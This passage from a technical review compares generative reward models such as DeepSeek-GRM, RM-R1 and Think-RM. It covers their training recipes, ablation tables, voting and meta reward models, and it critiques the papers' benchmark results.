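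According to DeepSeek, the first training stage used 186,000 filtered judgements and about 1.07 million examples of ordinary instruction-following. The second stage used GRPO on 237,000 samples. A judgement received a reward of 1 only if it scored the answer labelled best strictly higher than every other answer, so a tie for first place received −1. If there was only one answer, its score had to equal the label.

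Sets with several answers make this reward more informative than a plain choice between two. Suppose a judge assigned every answer a random whole number from 1 to 10. With two answers, the labelled one would come out strictly on top 45% of the time. With four answers, the chance falls to

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{s=1}^{10}\left(\frac{s-1}{10}\right)^3 = \frac{2025}{10000} \approx 20\%$$

Lucky guesses are less than half as common with four answers, so GRPO reinforces worthless reasoning less often. The reward still doesn't depend on the principles or the critique.

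DeepSeek-R1-Zero received a separate reward for keeping its output in the right format. SPCT instead uses a strong KL penalty, with β set at 0.08, eighty times the value used for DeepSeek-R1. The judge already wrote in the right format after the first stage, so penalizing drift from that model preserves the format. The penalty also guards against severe biases, which Liu, Wang and colleagues saw develop when it was weaker.

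The same penalty discourages the judge from developing new habits such as long reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had much more freedom to change because its penalty was weak and DeepSeek kept replacing the reference model with newer versions of the policy. A judge does not always need such a strong penalty. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports training judges by GRPO with a penalty coefficient of 0.001 and up to 8,192 tokens per judgement. However, those judges started from distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, so they wrote long traces from the start.

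DeepSeek-GRM also took much less computing to train than DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek reports about 35 hours on 128 Nvidia A100 chips for DeepSeek-GRM, or about 4,500 chip-hours. DeepSeek-R1-Zero took about 101,000 chip-hours on a faster type of chip.

### What each part of the training contributed

The researchers tested the judge on RewardBench, the two parts of PPE, and RMB, and averaged the four results. The fully trained 27-billion-parameter judge averaged 69.9. The table shows the results of leaving out parts of the recipe.

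| Version of the judge | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Full training | 69.9 |
| Full training, but no principles | 67.5 |
| First stage only | 68.8 |
| First stage only, without the filtered judgements | 66.1 |
| First stage only, without the general instruction data | 63.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, without the filtered judgements | 68.7 |

Writing principles raised the judge's score by 2.4 points. Reinforcement learning added only 1.1 points to a judge that had completed the warm-up stage, but 2.6 points to one that had not been trained on the filtered judgements. The second judge then scored almost as high as a judge trained with the warm-up alone. Imitation and reinforcement learning seem to have taught the judge much the same thing, which would explain why reinforcement learning added less after the warm-up.

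By comparison, reinforcement learning had raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME from 15.6% to more than 70%. The scales are not equivalent, since random guessing scores 50% on pairs but almost nothing on the AIME. Even so, a gain of one or two points is small, and these results show nothing like the steady improvement in mathematics.

### Voting and the meta reward model

Liu, Wang and colleagues used more computation after training by voting. They sampled up to 32 judgements of the same answers, shuffling their order to counter position bias, and added up each answer's scores.

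Adding scores can pick a different winner from counting verdicts. Suppose three judgements give answers A and B the scores 6 and 7, 6 and 7, and 9 and 4. Two of the three favour B, but A wins on the total, 21 to 18, because a judgement with a wide margin carries more weight than one with a narrow margin. Sums also allow finer distinctions. A single judgement has only ten possible scores, so ties are common, while the sum of 32 scores can take any whole value from 32 to 320.

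Each judgement has its own principles, and the researchers argue that more principles cover more of the considerations that matter. But some judgements are bad, and adding up the scores counts them along with the rest. The meta reward model filters them out. It is a scalar model that takes the question, the answers and a judgement as input, and estimates the probability that the verdict is correct. The researchers trained it on judgements marked right or wrong by comparing the verdict with the label. It ranks the sampled judgements, and only the highest-ranked ones count toward the total. If it filtered out the third judgement in the example above, B would win 14 to 12.

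| Method | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| 8 votes | 87.7 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 69.5 | 70.6 |
| 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| 32 votes with the meta model | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

Voting alone added 1.1 points and required generating 32 times as much text. The meta model added another 1.8 points. According to DeepSeek, using both made the judge outperform much larger generative reward models.

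The results on PPE Correctness show why voting can improve accuracy only slightly. If each of 32 verdicts were independently right 59.8% of the time, the majority would be right on about 87% of pairs, but accuracy rose only to 60.4%. The judge must therefore repeat the same mistakes on the same pairs, and voting can't correct an error that most of the votes share. The meta model added 2.8 points on this part, nearly five times as much as voting did.

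The source of that improvement is unclear. The meta model may filter out careless critiques. But its input includes the answers, so it may also score the answers itself and favour critiques that agree with its scores, which would make it partly an additional scalar reward model. Its training labels do not distinguish these explanations, because a careless critique that reaches the right verdict by luck is labelled good.

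*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* instead addresses this problem by comparing the judge's critiques with critiques written by people, so the critique is evaluated separately from the verdict. Its meta model also outputs a single number, but it continues to be updated while the judge trains, rather than being trained only afterward.

### Comparison with other kinds of reward model

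Liu, Wang and colleagues also built other kinds of reward models from Gemma-2-27B, using as much of the same training data as each design allowed. The figures below are for single judgements, without voting.

| Model | Kind | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-BTRM | Scalar, pointwise | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-PairRM | Scalar, pairwise | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
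| CLoud | Semi-scalar, pointwise | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| LLM-as-a-Judge | Generative, pairwise | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Generative, pointwise | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |

DeepSeek-GRM has the highest average only because of RMB, where it beats both scalar models by more than ten points. Without RMB, its average would be 70.2, behind the scalar models' 72.2 and 72.6. Since the overall ranking depends on RMB, a developer choosing between the models would want to know which benchmark resembles the intended use.

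On PPE Correctness, accuracy falls as models rely more on text. This is surprising because the benchmark's questions are checkable, which should favor a judge that reasons. The scalar models score 66.7% and 64.8%, the semi-scalar model 62.4%, and the generative models 59.8% and 58.8%. Even with 32 votes and the meta model, DeepSeek-GRM is 3.5 points behind the simplest scalar design. So writing text before the verdict does not by itself help on checkable questions. A short critique may even do harm if the judge commits to a mistaken argument and scores the answers to fit it.

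### Solving a problem and grading an answer

To find out why DeepSeek-GRM was weak on PPE Correctness, Liu, Wang and colleagues gave it a reference answer along with each question. Its accuracy rose from 59.8% to 91.6%.

The judge could therefore read the answers, compare them with a known solution, and turn the comparison into scores. What it mostly could not do was find the solution. A simple model gives an idea of the size of the gap. Suppose the judge works out the right answer for a share *s* of the pairs, grades those as accurately as it does with a reference, and guesses on the rest. Then

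$$0.916\,s + 0.5\,(1-s) = 0.598$$

and *s* comes to about 0.24. On this reckoning, the judge solved the problem for itself in roughly a quarter of the pairs. Real judges are less tidy, because a reader can sometimes spot a false step without knowing the right answer, and can also talk themselves out of a correct verdict. But the estimate fits the failure of voting on the same questions. Sampling 32 short judgements from a model that cannot solve the problem yields 32 unreliable opinions about it.

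A reference answer also makes the task easier by reducing the need for judgement. When the solution to an equation is 7, the judge only has to check which answer ends in 7, and a program could often do that. For this reason, DeepSeek suggests a rule-based verifier for questions that require a lot of reasoning. The card mentions a similar drop in performance on questions that depend on outside factual knowledge, where the judge may lack the relevant fact and cannot look it up.

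The experiment suggests that long reasoning should greatly improve judging in mathematics and code, where there is a solution to find. If judges fall short because they lack the solution, a judge that can work it out supplies its own reference answer. The experiment can't be run on a task like writing a letter of condolence, which has no reference answer, so it gives no reason to expect a similar gain there.

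### DeepSeek-R1 as a judge

DeepSeek-R1 could solve many such problems, so it was an obvious candidate. Liu, Wang and colleagues had it judge 300 items from RewardBench, about a tenth of the benchmark. The table compares its accuracy with that of DeepSeek-GRM-27B. The last column gives approximate standard errors for DeepSeek-R1. These are based on the assumption that the 300 items have the same mix of categories as the full benchmark, with about 36 from Chat, 46 from Chat Hard, 74 from Safety and 144 from Reasoning.

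| Category | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-GRM-27B | Difference | Standard error for DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.1 | 94.1 | +3.0 | 2.8 |
| Chat Hard | 73.7 | 78.3 | −4.6 | 6.5 |
| Safety | 73.3 | 88.0 | −14.7 | 5.1 |
| Reasoning | 95.6 | 83.8 | +11.8 | 1.7 |
| Overall | 84.9 | 86.0 | −1.1 | 2.2 |

For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* items, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

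With *p* = 0.85 and *n* = 300, the standard error is 2.1 points. Averaging the four categories to get the overall score makes it slightly larger.

The overall gap of 1.1 points is only half a standard error, so it does not show that DeepSeek-GRM is the better judge. The data are compatible with DeepSeek-R1 being almost six points worse or more than three points better. Liu, Wang and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1 scored below a 236-billion-parameter judge trained with only the first stage of SPCT. They concluded that long reasoning of the kind learned on reasoning tasks does not significantly improve a general-purpose reward model. That is right for this test, but a sample of 300 could easily miss an improvement of two or three points, which is as much as DeepSeek-GRM gained from voting and the meta model combined.

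The overall ranking also depends on how one averages the category scores. RewardBench weights the categories equally, although almost half of its items belong to Reasoning. Weighting the categories by number of items would put DeepSeek-R1 ahead, at about 87 to 85.

DeepSeek-R1 was much better than DeepSeek-GRM at judging mathematics and code, and probably worse at judging safety. Its lead of 11.8 points on Reasoning is about six times the standard error of the difference. The deficit of 14.7 points on Safety is nearly three times its standard error, which makes it less certain but still unlikely to be due to chance. These two differences nearly cancel in the average, so the category scores are more informative. On Chat and Chat Hard, the samples are too small to tell the two judges apart.

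The result on Reasoning is what we would expect from the experiment with reference answers. DeepSeek-R1 misjudges fewer than 5 in 100 pairs, compared with 16 for DeepSeek-GRM, presumably because DeepSeek-R1 can work out the solution and compare both answers with it. But this explanation combines findings from two different benchmarks, and nobody gave the two judges the same problems both with and without a reference.

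The result on Safety is harder to interpret. The Safety labels reflect a view about which requests a model should refuse, and DeepSeek-R1 may have reasoned well from a different view. It was trained on which answers to give, whereas DeepSeek-GRM was trained on preference labels and learned which responses they tend to favour. A long trace may also lead a judge to find reasons for answering a dangerous request or refusing a harmless one. Separate figures for dangerous and harmless requests would help to decide between these explanations.

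The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of long reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek-GRM-27B, although only 37 billion are active for each token. It also came from a different base model and had no special training as a judge. Its advantage on Reasoning could be partly due to its size, and its weakness on Safety could come from the lack of judge training. Later experiments that switch reasoning on and off within a single model avoid these problems.

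### How the length of judgements changed

If long reasoning helps a judge mainly on mathematics and code, reinforcement learning should lengthen its judgements mainly on those tasks. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared the length of DeepSeek-GRM's judgements before and after reinforcement learning, the second stage of its training. On RewardBench, judgements became longer in the Reasoning category, stayed nearly the same length in Chat, and became slightly shorter in Safety.

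The researchers read this as a sign that the judge had learned to use more computation where it helped. GRPO could produce this pattern without any reward for length, as it may have done in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Recalculating a step helps a judge reach the right verdict on a mathematical problem. When one answer to a chat question is clearly better, or when a prompt asks for instructions to build a weapon, the judge may identify the better answer immediately, so a longer critique would not increase its reward.

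The length bias that Liu, Chen and colleagues identified in GRPO is another possible explanation, since it should lengthen outputs most where the policy fails most. Of these three categories, DeepSeek-GRM was least accurate on Reasoning, at 83.8%, followed by Safety at 88.0% and Chat at 94.1%. The growth on Reasoning therefore fits both explanations, but the bias alone should have lengthened outputs on Safety slightly more than on Chat, and outputs on Safety shrank. A better test would compare the change in length for correct and incorrect judgements. If only the incorrect ones had grown, the bias would be the more likely cause.

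The judge did not develop traces of many thousands of tokens, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero had. DeepSeek's example code limits a judgement to 2,048 tokens, a sixteenth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's initial limit. The strong KL penalty also kept the judge close to a model that wrote short critiques, the instructions fixed the order in which it wrote, and the training was brief. Long reasoning was unlikely to appear under these restrictions even on questions where it would have helped, so the flat length on Chat is weak evidence that long reasoning is useless for judging conversation. The contrast between categories is better evidence, because judgements on Reasoning grew longer under the same restrictions.

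### Limitations that the researchers named

Liu, Wang and colleagues list the slowness of generative judges as the first limitation, but point out that a developer can sample several judgements in parallel, so eight take little longer than one. This doesn't reduce the computation, because the model still has to generate all eight.

They also acknowledge that DeepSeek-GRM trails scalar models on tasks whose answers can be checked. They suspect that a scalar model picks up hidden features that distinguish sound solutions from faulty ones, whereas a generative judge has to examine the solution, which takes stronger reasoning. They suggest reference answers and long reasoning as possible remedies, which is consistent with their own results for each.

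Another constraint is that both stages of SPCT and the meta model need labels showing which answer is better. *ConsistRM* (2026), which describes DeepSeek-GRM as an inspiration for later generative reward models, argues that relying on labels and on training in several stages holds the whole approach back. It proposes training a judge on the consistency of its own outputs instead. Labels would then no longer limit the amount of training data, but a judge's outputs can be consistent and still wrong on questions like those in PPE Correctness.

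For future work, Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest giving the judge tools such as a code interpreter or a search engine, which could supply the calculations and facts it lacks. They also suggest writing and storing the principles for a question in advance, so that the judge only has to write the critique when an answer arrives. Another suggestion is long reasoning, which they expected might help DeepSeek-GRM but would make an already slow judge slower. They did not train a version that used it.

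## RM-R1: imitating long judgements before reinforcement learning

The developers of DeepSeek-GRM left long reasoning to future work in their paper. A month later, in May 2025, *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented judges trained to reason at length. The group, based mainly at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on judgements written by stronger models, then used GRPO to reward correct verdicts. The RM-R1 judges are generative and pairwise, with 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

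### Solving the problem or writing a rubric

RM-R1 prompts the judge to first sort each item into one of two types. "Reasoning" covers mathematics, code and anything that requires specialist knowledge or several steps of inference. "Chat" covers open-ended or factual conversation, changes of style, safety questions and general requests for help.

For a reasoning item, the judge writes its own solution to the problem and compares both answers with it. DeepSeek-GRM had judged far more accurately when given a reference answer, but RM-R1 has to find the solution itself. If it makes a mistake, it may prefer an answer that contains the same mistake.

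For a chat item, the judge writes a rubric, gives each principle a weight and justifies its choices. It then compares the answers, quoting or summarising the relevant passages. Chen and colleagues call this a chain of rubrics. In their example, someone who keeps making mistakes at work asks whether to quit. One answer reassures the person and suggests talking to a mentor or supervisor. The other is just as fluent but suggests the job may not be right for someone who keeps messing up. The first answer does better under a rubric that includes empathy and psychological safety. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) groups RM-R1 with DeepSeek-GRM because both generate their own criteria.

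### Imitation, then reinforcement learning

The training data contained about 72,000 pairs of answers with preference labels. About two thirds were reasoning items, a quarter were chat and the rest were safety. Chen and colleagues had removed one source, mostly mathematics and code, that made up about 30% of their main dataset. They removed it because its worse answers consistently contained a formatting marker that the better ones lacked, so a judge could have earned full reward on those items just by looking for the marker.

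The warm-up fine-tuning used about 8,700 examples. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the judgements, and about a quarter of them reached the wrong verdict. OpenAI's o3 was given the correct verdicts and rewrote the wrong judgements. DeepSeek had found that judgements written with the correct verdict as a hint sometimes take shortcuts, so some of the examples may justify a verdict without really testing it.

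In this stage, the judge learns to reproduce the teacher's text. If *x* is the question with its two answers and *y* is the teacher's judgement followed by the correct verdict, training minimises

$$-\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *p* is the probability that the judge assigns to each token given everything before it. Every token counts, so the verdict is a tiny part of what the judge imitates. GRPO then uses the remaining 64,000 or so pairs and rewards only the verdict, with 1 if it matches the label and −1 otherwise. The judge writes seven judgements of each pair, with a limit of 8,192 tokens and a KL penalty of β = 0.001. DeepSeek-GRM's penalty was eighty times as strong, so RM-R1 had much more freedom to develop long reasoning.

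Chen and colleagues argue formally for following imitation with reinforcement learning. Suppose a judge can use either a sound criterion, which always gives the right verdict, or a shortcut, such as preferring the longer answer. Let ε be the share of warm-up items on which the shortcut gives the wrong verdict, and δ the share of reinforcement learning items on which it does. With a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, switching from the shortcut to the sound criterion reduces the imitation error by ε and raises the expected reward by δ. Filtering the warm-up examples for quality may remove most of the items on which the shortcut fails, leaving ε small. With invented values of ε = 1% and δ = 15%, imitation barely discourages the shortcut, and reinforcement learning discourages it much more strongly.

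The argument depends on that filtering, but RM-R1's training was not quite the same. Because o3 rewrote the failed judgements, the difficult items stayed in the warm-up data. Reinforcement learning also discourages a shortcut only if the shortcut sometimes leads to wrong verdicts in the training data. The formatting marker would have matched the right verdict throughout the source that the researchers removed, so reinforcement learning on that source would also have rewarded relying on the marker.

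### How much each ingredient added

Chen and colleagues used RewardBench to test how much each ingredient contributed, starting from the instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Each row after the second adds one ingredient to the row above.

| Version of the judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
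| Reinforcement learning alone | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| With rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| With sorting into two types | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| With warm-up (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

RM-R1 concludes that "RL training alone is insufficient". The full recipe does score higher, but reinforcement learning alone produced 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained, or about two thirds. Rubrics, sorting and warm-up added 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6 points.

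Each of these smaller steps is about as large as the standard error of a single average, roughly 0.6 points, so any one of them could be due to chance. Their total of 1.9 points is harder to attribute to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported a RewardBench score of 92.9 for RM-R1, so the revision changed the score by more than any of the three steps did.

The versions without warm-up also used a slightly different reward, which gave one point for a correct verdict and one for the right format. The difference should matter little once the judge has learned the format. If all seven judgements earn the format point, it raises every reward equally, and GRPO cancels it by subtracting the group's mean.

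The effect of reinforcement learning alone varied widely by category. Accuracy on Reasoning rose from 86.3% to 94.4%, eliminating nearly 60% of the errors. Errors fell by 28% on Chat Hard, where accuracy rose by 7.2 points, and by 22% on Safety. Accuracy on Chat fell from 95.8% to 92.5%, a difference of about a dozen of the category's 358 pairs, so the drop could partly be chance. The training data may also explain some of the pattern, since two thirds of the training pairs were reasoning items. Even so, the gain on Chat Hard shows that training on verdicts can help outside mathematics and code, at least when the task is to reject an answer that is only superficially attractive.

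Chen and colleagues also state that warm-up improved performance "across all axes", but accuracy on Reasoning fell from 96.3% to 95.2%. Nearly all the benefit was on Chat, where warm-up recovered most of what reinforcement learning had lost. Average accuracy on the other three categories barely changed, from 90.2% to 90.1%.

### Two judgements of a medical answer

Warm-up may also change the quality of judgements in ways that accuracy does not measure. Chen and colleagues compare two 14-billion-parameter judges, one trained with warm-up and one without, on a request for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Answer A is a bare list of eleven symptoms, including "painful red or yellow skin lesions" and vision loss. Answer B explains the disease, describes seven symptoms and advises seeing a healthcare provider. Answer B is labelled as the better one.

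Both judges classified the request as chat and wrote a rubric. The judge without warm-up weighted relevance at 40%, and comprehensiveness and clarity at 30% each. It rated A highly for its wide range of symptoms and clear organisation, described B's explanation as possibly unnecessary, and chose A. Its rubric did not include accuracy, so it did not check whether the symptoms were correct.

RM-R1 weighted accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%. Its output justified the weight on accuracy on the grounds that correct information is crucial in medicine. It also included the objection that skin lesions and vision loss are not typical of the disease, and the model chose response B.

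The second judgement does examine the content, but it gets some of the medicine wrong. Vision loss is a recognised complication of sickle-cell disease, because blocked blood vessels can damage the retina. The judge also overlooked that B leaves out jaundice and swollen hands and feet, two common signs that A lists. The verdict matched the label, so this judgement would have earned the full reward in training. A better rubric led the judge to examine the content, but neither the rubric nor the reward ensured that the judge assessed it correctly.

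The sorting step may have contributed to the error. The prompt puts factual conversation under chat and specialist knowledge under reasoning, and a medical question fits both. If the judge had classified this question as reasoning, it would have had to write its own list of symptoms before evaluating A's and B's.

### Length and reward during training

Chen and colleagues tracked the length of judgements and the reward while training the 14-billion-parameter judge. Without warm-up, the judgements grew steadily longer and the reward rose, but it fell sharply near the end of training. With warm-up, the judgements started out longer, shortened, and then lengthened again, while the reward rose smoothly.

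The researchers suggest overfitting as a possible cause of the collapse. But the run lasted about 70 steps of 1,024 pairs each, roughly one pass through the data, so the judge had little opportunity to memorise individual pairs. The reward in this run included a point for format, so it could also have fallen because some judgements no longer ended in a readable verdict. Separate curves for format and correctness would show which part of the reward fell.

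The heights of the two reward curves are not comparable. A judge that is right 85% of the time averages 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 when the rewards are 1 and −1, but 1.85 when it gets one point for a correct verdict and another for the correct format.

The changes in length were small. In Chen and colleagues' graphs, the average length stays between 500 and 650 tokens without warm-up, and between 760 and 840 with it. Neither judge reached the roughly thousand tokens that count as long reasoning, even though the limit was 8,192 tokens and the KL penalty was weak. Tight restrictions therefore can't explain the short judgements here, though they could explain DeepSeek-GRM's.

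One possible reason is that RM-R1 had less training. It wrote about 450,000 judgements during reinforcement learning, compared with about 5.3 million outputs for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Another is that a judge can often pick the better of two answers without much work, so extra reasoning earns little more reward.

### Larger token budgets

To test whether more reasoning improves judging, Chen and colleagues trained versions of a 14-billion-parameter model with limits of 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens per judgement. They tested each version with the limit used in its training. They started from a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, so it already wrote long traces.

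Average accuracy on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB rose from about 76% with the smallest budget to nearly 80% with the largest, or roughly one percentage point for each doubling of the budget. The researchers conclude that longer reasoning chains improve judging.

However, the token budget is only an upper limit, and the experiment does not separate better reasoning from fewer interrupted judgements. A model trained on long traces may run out of tokens before it gives a verdict, and a missing verdict counts as wrong. Training under the same limit should have taught the model to finish in time, though perhaps not always. The average could also rise even if the extra tokens helped only on mathematics and code, so it does not show where the improvement occurred.

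Larger models also benefited more from RM-R1's training. The relative improvement grew roughly linearly with model size from 7 to 32 billion parameters, which RM-R1 interprets as a scaling law. It tested only three sizes, so its extrapolation to 72 billion parameters is a guess.

### Starting from models that already wrote long traces

Chen and colleagues also trained judges from DeepSeek's fine-tuned Qwen models at all three sizes. These models already wrote long traces, so the researchers skipped the warm-up on judgements and went straight to reinforcement learning. Comparing these judges with those that started from ordinary instruction-following models gives some indication of what long reasoning learned elsewhere adds to judging. The table shows the difference in RM-Bench accuracy in percentage points. A positive number means the judge that started from DeepSeek's model was more accurate.

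| Parameters | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | −2.6 | +16.9 | +1.6 | −7.3 |
| 14 billion | −3.8 | +15.1 | +8.9 | +0.5 |
| 32 billion | −1.1 | +11.6 | +7.3 | +1.5 |

At every size, the judges built from long-reasoning models were much better at mathematics, somewhat better at code and slightly worse at chat. They had no consistent advantage on safety. DeepSeek-R1 showed a similar pattern as a judge, but here the two judges in each comparison are the same size and were both trained to judge. The 7-billion-parameter comparison is the least fair because DeepSeek built the long-reasoning model from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, which may explain that judge's weakness on safety.

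The largest of these judges averaged 83.9% on RM-Bench and scored 76.7% on its hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the scalar model with the best average across the three benchmarks, scored 44.8% on those comparisons, even though it beat every RM-R1 judge on RewardBench with 95.1%.

### Fine-tuning on verdicts alone

A judge can improve by learning what the labels tend to favour, without reasoning any better. To separate this effect from better reasoning, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter model to output only the correct verdict, with no judgement before it. The table compares this fine-tuned model with RM-R1 and two intermediate versions.

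| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| Verdicts only, all data | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Warm-up, then verdicts only | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
| Verdicts only, warm-up items | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 76.6 |
| Warm-up only | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.2 |

On RewardBench, the model that wrote no reasoning came within half a point of RM-R1. A model could therefore achieve most of the improvement in the earlier ablation, from 85.8 to 91.4, without writing any reasoning. RM-R1's 3.8-point lead in the overall average comes mainly from RMB, where it led by 7.1 points, and partly from RM-Bench, where it led by 3.7.

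RM-R1's lead on RMB is surprising if reasoning helps only with mathematics and code, because RMB tests helpfulness and harmlessness on real users' prompts, many of which have no checkable answer. Writing a rubric may help the judge apply the right standard to an unfamiliar request. Alternatively, RM-R1 may have kept a general judgement that training on verdicts alone damaged. The model trained only on verdicts scored lower on RMB after training on all the data than after training on the 8,700 warm-up items, and Qwen2-72B-Instruct, an older and larger model with no special training as a judge, scored 72.3. The untrained 32-billion-parameter model's RMB score would help distinguish these explanations.

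The comparison uses the same pairs of answers, but for each warm-up item RM-R1 received a full judgement by a much stronger model, while the other judge received only a verdict. The version that had the warm-up and was then trained on verdicts partly addresses this difference, since it also learned from the teachers' judgements, and it averaged only 77.8. Exposure to those judgements was therefore not enough by itself, though the later training may have erased what the model had learned from them. A closer comparison would use a judge that had the same warm-up and was then rewarded by GRPO for verdicts given without any written reasoning.

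## Think-RM, J1 and Reward Reasoning Models: free-form thinking before a verdict

RM-R1 requires each judgement to contain a worked solution for reasoning items or a weighted rubric for chat. Three other judges from 2025 leave the form of the reasoning open. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Think-RM*, fine-tuned a small model on a stronger model's long traces before using GRPO. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced judges called RRMs, trained directly with GRPO without example judgements. Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 the same way, but on pairs they generated automatically.

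The prompts still mention criteria. Think-RM's prompt lists helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and safety. J1's prompt instructs the judge to state its own criteria and, when useful, to write a reference answer. The reward depends only on the verdict, and the judge can take up the criteria in any order, revise its assessment, and write as much as the token limit allows.

| | Think-RM | RRM | J1 |
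|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces | Llama (8 and 70 billion) and Qwen3-32B |
| Example judgements | About 6,000 | None | None |
| Training pairs | About 6,000 | About 420,000 | 22,000 |
| Reward for a right or wrong verdict | 1 or 0 | 1 or −1 | 1 or 0 |
| Judgements per pair in GRPO | 8 | 16 | 5 |
| Token limit in GRPO | 4,096 | 8,192 | 4,096 |

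### Think-RM: learning from the longest correct trace

Hong and colleagues, at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Amazon, began with about 10,000 pairs of answers from HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset with human verdicts and written reasons. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, judged each pair ten times. The researchers dropped the pairs it never judged correctly and, for each of the others, kept the longest reasoning trace that reached the right verdict. They expected longer traces to contain more second thoughts and changes of approach.

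They tested this choice by training another judge on the shortest correct trace for each pair. The judge trained on the longest traces was more accurate on every benchmark, though it also wrote more. Both judges were trained with the same pairs and the same teacher, so this is fairly direct evidence that imitating longer traces helps.

In one of Think-RM's traces, the judge compares two recipes for tahu gejrot, an Indonesian tofu dish. It first favours recipe B because recipe A is unfinished. Later, the trace mentions that the sauce typically contains kecap manis, a sweet soy sauce, which A includes but B replaces with ordinary soy sauce, and the judge's assessment of B becomes less favourable. No program can check which recipe is better, but the longer trace allowed the judge to bring in a relevant fact.

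After the warm-up, the model was trained with GRPO and rewarded for correct verdicts. The whole training took about four hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips. The table shows accuracy and average length before and after reinforcement learning. HelpSteer2 here means held-out pairs from the training dataset, and HelpSteer3 is a more varied and difficult successor.

| Benchmark | Accuracy after warm-up | Accuracy after GRPO | Tokens after warm-up | Tokens after GRPO |
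|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 74.9 | 81.5 | 1,336 | 1,019 |
| HelpSteer3 | 71.5 | 73.3 | 1,588 | 1,125 |
| RewardBench | 85.4 | 86.4 | 2,267 | 1,423 |
| RM-Bench | 75.2 | 75.1 | 3,229 | 1,799 |

Reinforcement learning shortened the traces on every benchmark, by 44% on RM-Bench. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the judge dropping redundant steps it had learned from QwQ. Selecting the longest of ten traces would have favoured such steps. The token limit may also have contributed. The warm-up allowed sequences of up to 16,384 tokens, but under GRPO a judgement that reached 4,096 tokens without a verdict received no reward.

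GRPO improved accuracy a lot on HelpSteer2 but not on RM-Bench, where the traces had been longest. So it seems mainly to have taught the judge what HelpSteer2's annotators prefer. On RM-Bench, all of the improvement came from the warm-up, and GRPO reduced the compute the judge used.

### One long trace or sixteen short judgements

A developer with a fixed number of tokens per judgement can generate one long trace or several short ones. To compare the two, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model to write short judgements and took a majority vote of sixteen. They trained one short judge on reasons written by human annotators and another on the brief explanations that QwQ gives after its long reasoning.

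| Judge | RewardBench | Tokens | RM-Bench | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons, one judgement | 80.8 | 113 | 67.8 | 102 |
| Human reasons, 16 votes | 81.8 | 1,597 | 68.1 | 1,535 |
| QwQ's explanations, one judgement | 78.3 | 453 | 67.5 | 401 |
| QwQ's explanations, 16 votes | 79.3 | 6,767 | 68.6 | 6,341 |
| Think-RM, warm-up only | 85.4 | 2,267 | 75.2 | 3,229 |
| Think-RM | 86.4 | 1,423 | 75.1 | 1,799 |

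On RewardBench, one long trace beat sixteen votes by 4.5 points with about the same amount of text. The figure of 1,597 for sixteen votes may be slightly low, since 16 × 113 is 1,808, but correcting it would only favour Think-RM. On RM-Bench, the long trace beat the best voting result by 6.5 points with less than a third of the text. Voting added at most about one point to either short judge. As with DeepSeek-GRM, the votes probably shared most of their mistakes.

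Think-RM was already well ahead of the short judges after only its warm-up, so their lack of reinforcement learning can't explain its lead. A more serious objection is that Think-RM and the judge trained on human reasons had different teachers. The judge trained on QwQ's explanations had the same teacher as Think-RM and did no better than the one trained on human reasons, although it learned to state QwQ's conclusions without the reasoning that led to them. A closer test would use GRPO to train a judge to reason well in a hundred tokens, then take a vote over several of its judgements. The short judgements would also finish sooner, because they can run in parallel.

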